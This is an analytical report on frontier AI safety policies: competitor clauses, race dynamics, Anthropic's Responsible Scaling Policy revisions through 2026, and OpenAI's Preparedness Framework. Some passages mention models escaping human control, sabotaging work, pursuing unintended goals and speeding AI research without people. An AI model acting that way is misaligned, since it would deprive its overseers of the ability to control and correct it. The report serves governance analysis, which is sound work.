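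In the same example, one company cannot enforce an absolute limit alone. If one of the five drops out, the total falls only to 0.8 per cent. Three would have to drop out to bring it below 0.5 per cent. All five could stay if each halved its risk to 0.1 per cent, but someone would have to divide up the limit and check that each company kept to its share.

The risks add up in this example because each model is a separate source of danger, but they may not when the harm depends on a person who can choose between models. Suppose anyone can download a rival's model, which has no safeguards, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that terrorists will use it to make a biological weapon. A second developer has an equally capable model with filters that block such requests. If every would-be attacker already knows about the rival's model and can use it just as easily, removing the filters would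 leave the total at 1 per cent, so the second developer's marginal risk would be close to zero.

The argument is strongest in this case, because a fixed limit would require the developer to keep paying for filters and turning away some legitimate researchers without protecting anyone.

But the result depends heavily on what attackers would otherwise have done. Suppose that, without filters, the second model would give attackers a 0.2 per cent chance of success each year. If 95 per cent of that chance comes from people who would have succeeded with the rival's model anyway, the developer adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk. If the figure is 50 per cent, the developer adds 0.1 percentage points, ten times as much.

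In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London examined when such substitution is realistic. They argue that the total risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because attackers can do more harm by combining models with different strengths.

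The argument is even weaker for harm that nobody intends. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, more people will receive it when a second company also relaxes its safeguards. If each of two models has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 per cent. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

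Someone who adds nothing to the total risk may still be responsible for the harm. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. If courts accepted that defence from all five, nobody would be liable for a death that the owners caused together, so courts in some jurisdictions hold each owner liable in such cases.

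### Clauses that let developers follow their rivals

Measuring risk against a baseline is normal in other industries. European transport regulators, for example, expect a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare. AI developers are unusual in using competitors as the baseline. Williams and colleagues point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. In October 2025 they found comparisons with competitors, explicit or implied, in at least six of thirteen frontier safety frameworks.

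Section 4.3 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed clause. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces how Anthropic's equivalent changed between 2023 and 2026.

| Policy | When rivals' conduct affects the developer's safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must rigorously confirm this. It may then lower its safeguards only if overall risk does not meaningfully increase, it announces the change, and it stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to show this |
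| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | Its model is not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security | None in the clause itself |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe | Anthropic would loosen its limits only in consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act |
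| Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic will adopt some stronger safeguards only if others do or if it has a clear lead | The board and an oversight trust must approve any risk report that relies partly on marginal risk |

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer is useful because two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other. But the promise sets no minimum level of safeguards, so if a third company had almost none, OpenAI could lower its own to just above that level, provided it judged the overall effect on risk to be small.

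OpenAI also takes rivals into account in ordinary release decisions, which section 4.2 covers. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", and the three conditions of section 4.3 do not apply. OpenAI defines its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons by comparison with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release cannot move that threshold. But such a release can reduce the safeguards OpenAI requires once a model has crossed the threshold.

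Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, had no competitor clause. In the second, in February 2025, the company wrote that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in version 3.0 but argued that some measures have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them. This is reasonable for theft, because a thief has little need to break into a careful company if an equally capable model can be taken from a careless one. The clause would be easier to trust if Google DeepMind had to announce when it relied on it.

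Anthropic first wrote its clause for an emergency, then widened it to cover any competitor with weaker safeguards. It still said it would apply strong safeguards by default and lower them only if rivals fell short. Version 3.0 reversed that default for some future safeguards and also dropped the promise to pause.

Meta's framework of February 2025 went further by building the comparison into the threshold. A model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies each have a model that could enable the same attack, neither model is critical, because the attacker could use the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. Microsoft and Amazon also compare their models with what is already available, but in more general terms.

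### Why the comparison tends to favour loosening

A company that wants to use a competitor clause first has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own. Assessing the danger can be hard even for a model's developer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections because it could not determine whether the model had crossed a threshold. Companies know far less about their rivals' models. They may rely on press releases that exaggerate what a rival's model can do, and they cannot see safeguards that the rival keeps confidential. Overestimating a rival's capabilities or missing its safeguards makes lowering one's own safeguards look safer than it is, and a company under commercial pressure has little reason to look for these mistakes.

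Williams and colleagues argue that these clauses could erode standards even if every company measured perfectly. One careless developer could set off a sudden race to the bottom, as others lowered their safeguards to keep up. Standards could also slip gradually, as they did for the shuttle's O-rings, if many companies each made a change small enough to defend on its own. This could happen faster among AI companies, because each company's decision becomes part of the baseline for the others.

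A developer that weakens its safeguards because a rival's are weaker is engaging in threshold drift, since the rival's safeguards are not evidence that the technology is less dangerous. The decision could still be right if the safeguard no longer protects anyone, as with the downloadable model. But the developer should be able to show this for the particular safeguard it wants to remove.

Williams and colleagues at GovAI recommended that nobody accept such clauses as best practice without much more analysis and public discussion, but they did not call for a ban. Williams and Freund agreed with Anthropic that companies face a real collective action problem, in which each would lose by acting alone, and concluded that Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation. They also suggested that Anthropic make promises that do not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing or investment for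 its safety goals, or board approval before it releases especially capable models.

### How a prediction can make itself true

The claim that others will build it anyway combines three predictions: that a rival will build the technology, that it will do so about as soon, and that its safeguards will be no better. The case for looking only at marginal risk depends on all three. If a rival would take five years longer, a developer that goes ahead now adds five years of risk that nobody would otherwise have faced. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, distinguishes whether a technology will be built from when. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it argues that people cannot prevent superintelligence altogether but could delay it until 2040.

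Rivals' choices also depend on what they expect of each other. Suppose two developers each choose whether to hold back or race. Each values the outcome at 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, its expected value is 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better only if *p* is above two-thirds.

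If each developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other will hold back, both will race. This will confirm their doubts about each other, although both would have preferred to hold back together. If each had put the chance at 80 per cent, both would have held back, and their expectations would also have been confirmed.

The problem is harder if racing alone is worth 5 instead, because each developer then does better by racing, whatever it expects its rival to do. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) drew the same comparison. More trust would not help in that case, but an enforceable agreement or a law could. Which version is closer to reality depends partly on how dangerous developers believe the race is, because winning is worth less to a company that expects to lose control of what it builds.

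The biologists who followed the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 showed that competitors can hold back together. But restraint was easier for them because they were a small profession temporarily giving up two types of experiment, before their technique had produced anything to sell.

### What happened in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a stop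 or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

In the open letter reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. That supports the inevitability argument as it applies to a single company. But they also believed that governments and companies could slow the whole field with the right tools, so they did not regard its pace as beyond human control.

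In June, Amodei proposed that the government require testing and be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that democratic governments and industry manage the pace together, and that the United States seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

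Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines possible legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, and the overall pace of development. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. But he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise is hard to reconcile with the inevitability argument, since a company that expects others to build the technology regardless would gain little by stopping. It also depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, so outsiders would struggle to tell when it should take effect.

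On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits of their own. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

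A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing such limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). A numerical limit, like the one on earthquakes in England, would be harder to reinterpret than a phrase such as "sufficient safeguards". But perplexity measures a model's ability, so developers would still need to decide how much ability is dangerous.

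In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too dismissive of the requirement to demonstrate safeguards, but his point is stronger when applied to the limits themselves. Altman and Brockman would let developers loosen them as safety techniques improve and as human capabilities grow. Better safety techniques would be a good reason to revise a limit. Growth in human capabilities is a weaker reason, because if it includes what people can do with AI's help, every improvement in AI could raise the limit on AI.

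Supporters of all these proposals give up little until the proposals become binding. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, and insists that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A rule that slows every company down could help the leading one stay ahead.

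Recent events show that governments and companies can slow AI development, at least briefly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in mid-July that the US government had intervened twice within five weeks to restrict or delay access to frontier models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported a delay in training at Anthropic, and OpenAI paused some of its training over the summer. These episodes do not show that rivals would slow down in response.

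### Would China stop?

People who doubt that other developers would also hold back most often cite China. American legislation does not bind Chinese companies, and Amodei wrote in September that not building AI could put it in the hands of authoritarian powers. If an American developer held back a dangerous model and a Chinese developer released an equally dangerous one a few weeks later, the delay would have achieved little.

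The objection is weaker when the leading country is well ahead. If the closest rival is six months behind, a developer in the leading country could spend three months on better safeguards and still be first, unless the rival caught up in that time. As Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argued in November that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways of holding China back. Mowshowitz agrees, but criticises Anthropic for racing to build superintelligence while trying to set an example on safety, because this also encourages others to race.

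A lead over China allows a delay of months, but a longer slowdown would need China's agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out how such an agreement could work even if the American and Chinese governments did not trust each other. A coalition led by the two countries would cap the computation anyone could use to train a model. Inspectors would enforce the cap by tracking AI chips and checking how owners used them. The coalition would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. The plan's proposers believed it would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but warned that further advances in AI could undermine it.

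Nothing close to such an agreement exists. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline does not limit what either country builds, but it could give each government some direct information about the other. The inevitability argument now relies on assumptions about the other country instead.

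## Anthropic: from a promise to pause to published risk reports

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy included a commitment to pause, which Anthropic removed in February 2026, arguing that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful rivals would take the lead. The company now publishes regular reports on how dangerous its models are and why it is going ahead with them.

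### The promise and its first revisions

The original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), much as NIH had graded laboratories from P1 to P4. Anthropic would pause development and release if a model needed a higher level of safeguards than the company had ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called this a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

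The promise to pause was less firm than it sounded, because a footnote contained the escape clause about competitors. Anthropic had also left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, because it expected to learn more before any model needed them.

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times and keeps a public log of the changes (Anthropic, 2026). The main changes up to May 2026 were as follows.

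| Date | Version | What changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Anthropic promised to pause if the required safeguards were not ready, and to test its models every three months | Starting point |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Tests every six months; interim measures allowed while the full safeguards were not ready | Looser |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes; two separate thresholds for automated AI research | More detailed |
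| May 2025 | 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, or insiders working for a state | Looser |
| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | No pause commitment; the lower threshold for AI research removed; new reports and public goals | Looser, with more disclosure |
| 2 April 2026 | 3.1 | A clearer definition of the AI research threshold; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause | Clearer |
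| 29 April 2026 | 3.2 | Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, may demand outside review and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 26 May 2026 | 3.3 | A rewritten threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Hard to compare |

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late and said the extra time had improved them. It then doubled the interval between rounds, from three months to six, so that staff would not have to rush. That reasoning supports a few days' grace better than three more months, in which a developer can release a much stronger model. Anthropic also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that one set was not designed to show the safety margin mentioned in the policy.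 It judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk, and it did not need anyone outside the company to agree.

In May 2025, the same month it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic excluded more insiders from the list of thieves those safeguards had to stop. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the change a minor revision. Skilled employees are hard to stop, but the danger from them had not shrunk. The company now advises the industry that, at the highest threshold, safeguards should hold even against a malicious chief executive.

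### Claude Opus 4.6: the same threshold with weaker evidence

Anthropic worries about automated AI research because it could speed up AI development and bring every other danger sooner. Version 2.2 set the first threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing unintended goals and explain how it had reduced those risks.

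In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and determined that the model was below this threshold. On 10 February it added that ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

In a passage reproduced in the newsletter *The Memo* (2026), Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests for AI research, scoring too close to the maximum for the results to rule anything out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. Their judgements probably varied widely, since staff estimates of the model's productivity gains ranged from 30 to 700 per cent.

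METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which covered any chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40 per cent, the survey would have produced the same reassuring result. A company needs to know that the chance of a danger is small before ruling it out, but this question could establish only that the chance was below 50 per cent.

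Five employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard in this case, but it noted that staff may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. One of the five never directly answered the question, although Anthropic had written that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic also told staff in the survey's opening line that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 in or out.

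METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate by itself, and based its judgement largely on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. That public use came after the release, so it could not have supported the decision to release the model.

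Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He thought the release was probably right, but that the system for making that decision had "broken down" and every other developer's system was worse.

Anthropic took one precaution that its decision did not strictly call for. When it released the previous model, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, and that report satisfied much of what crossing the threshold would have required. This is a reasonable way to handle a result too close to call. But the threshold's wording had stayed the same while the evidence used to judge it shifted from automated tests to the opinions of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks after publishing the report.

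### What version 3.0 kept and what it gave up

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. The table lists both as they stand in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
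| Models that can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses of the model; advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security strong enough to stop theft by states |
| Widely trusted AI systems that could carry out sabotage | Publish their abilities, their behaviour, how Anthropic monitors them and the overall risk | A strong argument that they will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
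| Models that automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Run ambitious security projects; log and analyse critical development work; test the models' alignment; publish the findings, with outside review | Strong arguments covering theft by leading states, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

Anthropic's promises become less definite as the danger grows. For known weapons, it promises specific protections that it already had. For automated research, it promises projects and reports, but not that they will be enough. It says it cannot follow the industry recommendations on its own.

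Anthropic still promises to delay in one case. If it has, or is about to have, a model past the AI research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic also changed its thresholds for AI research. Before version 3.0 there were two, one for doing the work of an entry-level researcher and one for a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. Version 3.0 kept only the second, which a model would meet if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. A model that could do all of Anthropic's entry-level research but sped up progress by only 50% would therefore no longer cross an AI research threshold.

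Version 3.1 explained that the doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity, because twice the effort may not bring twice the progress. The current version gives an example in which developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, which together have the effect of a ninefold increase in scale. Two such years amount to an 81-fold increase, so a developer would have to achieve that in one year to count as moving twice as fast. Anthropic would also have to find it plausible that automated research, and not just more staff or chips, accounted for much of the change. Alternatively, it would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

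The changes to the weapons thresholds are harder to judge. In March 2025 Anthropic set the upper threshold at substantial help to a state programme with moderate resources. A model now crosses it by allowing a well-funded team to develop and use a new weapon without one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. A team with a few million dollars has less expertise than a state, so a weaker model might be enough to help it. But replacing a scarce specialist is a higher bar than giving substantial help. Anthropic said its revision in version 3.3 matched the danger better, which would make it an ordinary correction. Anthropic compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline is fixed.

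Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the text and guessed that Anthropic no longer thought those risks likely to be catastrophic.

### Reports, goals and outside reviewers

The company introduced three things to make up for the weaker promises.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all the models it has released and some that only its staff use. For each danger, it must describe its evidence, its safeguards and the absolute risk that remains, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It has promised to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if rivals' models make the marginal risk small. If it finds that an internal model is significantly more dangerous than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

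The second addition is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to lower one simply because it is failing to meet it. This guards directly against threshold drift, but only weakly, because the company itself decides why it is changing a goal. The early record is fairly good. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a goal of building an internal system that finds ways around its biological and chemical filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. By its own assessment, the company met this goal in October 2026, ahead of the January 2027 target. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in the same month Anthropic also gave itself until 15 January 2027 to produce a policy framework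 on the pace of AI development.

The third is outside review, which Anthropic must commission only when a Risk Report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a nearly complete version of the report. They can criticise Anthropic's reasoning in public but cannot stop a release.

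### The argument over the pause commitment

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave unclear results, and stronger models are released before such trials finish. Second, politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth, so crossing a threshold was unlikely to persuade governments to act. Third, one company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards for higher levels alone. The research organisation RAND had described the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

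The ambiguity is a poor reason for a looser rule, because it gives a developer no grounds for thinking its models are safer. Anthropic itself had responded to the same uncertainty in 2025 by switching on stronger safeguards. The point about impossible safeguards is true and important, but a pause commitment exists for that situation. If a company has promised to stop whenever it cannot protect a model, and finds that it will soon be unable to, it has a reason to prepare to stop. Anthropic's case therefore depends again on the argument about competitors, its claim that the world would be less safe if it stopped while others continued.

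According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argued that the old policy gave Anthropic a strong reason not to admit that a model had crossed a higher threshold. Admitting it would have forced the company to adopt expensive safeguards or pause. The survey on Opus 4.6 shows how this incentive could affect the result without anyone lying, since the people running it knew which answer would be easier for the company. Removing the penalty should make it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model has crossed a threshold, but it also means that less happens when it does.

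Critics accused Anthropic of letting people treat the promise as unconditional and then describing it as conditional. Some said that employees had repeatedly told them the policy was binding on the company, and that people had made career decisions because of this. Karnofsky acknowledged that giving up "implied unilateral commitments" to pause was the biggest change in version 3.0. The critics object to the word "implied". The escape clause was in a footnote, and the opening of the policy described a public commitment without any such condition. Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic had given the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. The critics are right about how an ordinary reader would have understood the policy, even if Anthropic never gave up its right to change it.

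Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They worried mainly that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas admitting a high risk in a report and justifying the release will not. They also feared that other developers would copy the weaker promises without the new reports. But Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and it had promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards when those were more effective and cost about the same.

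They then compared Anthropic's options. Keeping the promise and pausing would have meant falling behind, and they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to do it. Keeping the promise and later using the escape clause would have given the company a reason to play down how much risk it was adding. They preferred what Anthropic did, which was to drop the promise and explain why, because they considered honesty better than a commitment that nobody will keep.

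### From the August report to a pause in releases

Anthropic published its second risk report, which runs to 186 pages, in August 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and changed its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The ASL-3 protections were the firmest promise in version 3.0, so the gap shows that a safeguard can remain in a policy without fully working. Outsiders might not have learned of the gap without the report.

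The Trust could have requested an outside review of this report but had not done so (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*). METR reviewed parts of it anyway, by arrangement with the company. The terms of METR's first review let Anthropic redact the review or block its publication, but Anthropic did neither (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

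In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of less than 2x. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that the figures in the private version of the report implied 1.97x. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

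No available measurement could have settled the matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's wider estimate as roughly double the earlier rate of progress, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, which puts the threshold of 2 in the middle. Readers could not check the estimate either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

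Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on the models it had. The policy allows this, and the precaution is sensible because faster progress appears in test results only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, met the threshold, but it called that assessment uncertain.

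The declaration appeared in an amendment to the documents for Anthropic's planned share sale. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In the first version, on 26 October, Anthropic had warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei wrote that the purpose was to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause fulfilled part of a promise the company had dropped nine months earlier. That promise also covered training, and under it Anthropic had told outsiders in advance what would trigger a pause.

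These events partly support both sides of the argument. Anthropic declared a threshold met after the penalty for doing so had shrunk, which fits Karnofsky's reasoning, and it paused releases although critics had feared that it would not. But the new policy may not be the reason, because METR had just published its doubts and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose what it knows. The threshold Anthropic declared met was also the higher of the two in the old policy, and it would have faced the question earlier if it had kept the lower one.

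### Revision or drift?

When Anthropic wrote version 3.0, it had no new evidence that the danger had shrunk. Its reasons concerned rivals, politics, the difficulty of measurement and the limits of what one company could achieve, and its estimates of some risks rose over the following months. Removing the pause commitment and the lower threshold for AI research was therefore threshold drift. The insider exclusion of 2025 was also drift, on a smaller scale. The ASL-3 protections were not, because Anthropic kept them, and the gap in the filters was a failure to carry out the policy, not a change to it.

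The timing strengthens the case for drift. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels, and it removed the first AI research threshold two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out that a model had crossed it. Waiting until a model had clearly crossed the threshold would have been worse, but a limit can't restrain a company that removes it as its models get close.

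Anthropic was much more open than DOE, which had rewritten its reactor rules without telling the public that the new ones existed. Anthropic published each new version of its policy, usually with the changes marked, and explained the largest revision at length, including which parts of its original plan had failed. The exceptions to this good record are the removal of nuclear weapons from the policy and the quiet declaration in November.

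Independence was the weakest point. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Nobody outside Anthropic had to agree to version 3.0, and outside reviewers judge the company's reports but cannot set its thresholds. This is changing a little. The Trust gained its power over reviews two months after version 3.0, and Amodei wrote in November that outside evaluators had begun working within the company. The same two executives still make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough to go ahead, so under the current policy they will normally decide when the safeguards have caught up and releases can resume.

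## OpenAI: what happened when a model reached the top threshold

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, none of its models had clearly reached the level that would have tested that promise. OpenAI kept a comparable rule in its Preparedness Framework, and in August 2026 it had to decide how to apply the rule to Astra, its next flagship model. The rule required OpenAI to stop developing any model that reached the top level of danger until the company had specified what safeguards would be good enough. In practice, OpenAI paused part of the work, strengthened its safeguards and began releasing Astra on 3 September. It still does not appear to have published a standard for adequate safeguards.

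### What changed between 2023 and 2025

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of the framework that December. It covered four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act on their own. OpenAI would rate a model low, medium, high or critical for each danger, once without safeguards and once with them. The rating with safeguards determined what the company could do next. Version 2 replaced this system in April 2025.

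| Subject | December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Only if the model rates medium or below with safeguards | A model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Further development | Only if the model rates high or below with safeguards | For a model with Critical capability, OpenAI halts development until it has specified a standard for the safeguards |
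| Persuasion | One of the four dangers | Outside the framework |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Rated together with chemical and biological weapons | A topic for research |
| Models that can survive and copy themselves without help | Critical | A topic for research |
| Critical level for finding and exploiting unknown software flaws | In all software | In many well-protected critical systems |

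The two release rules are similar. In 2023 OpenAI could release a dangerous model if safeguards brought its rating down to medium, and under version 2 it can do so if safeguards make the risk small enough. OpenAI made a bigger change to how it checks the safeguards. It had planned to repeat its capability tests with the safeguards switched on, but in version 2 it called that approach "flawed" and asked for separate evidence on each safeguard. This is reasonable, because a model that refuses every question in a test may still answer someone who has found a way round its refusals. But outsiders no longer have a definite rating to check, because OpenAI decides how much risk can remain under the new requirement to "sufficiently minimize" it.

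OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), said that version 2 had stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the standard for High models "super vague" and said nobody could tell how much assurance would be enough. It also welcomed one addition: OpenAI would now consider the danger from models that only its own staff use and that are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend.

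Version 2 counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. HSE's criterion for major industrial accidents, by comparison, starts at 50 deaths. OpenAI said it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get the most attention, and that it handles smaller harms through other policies.

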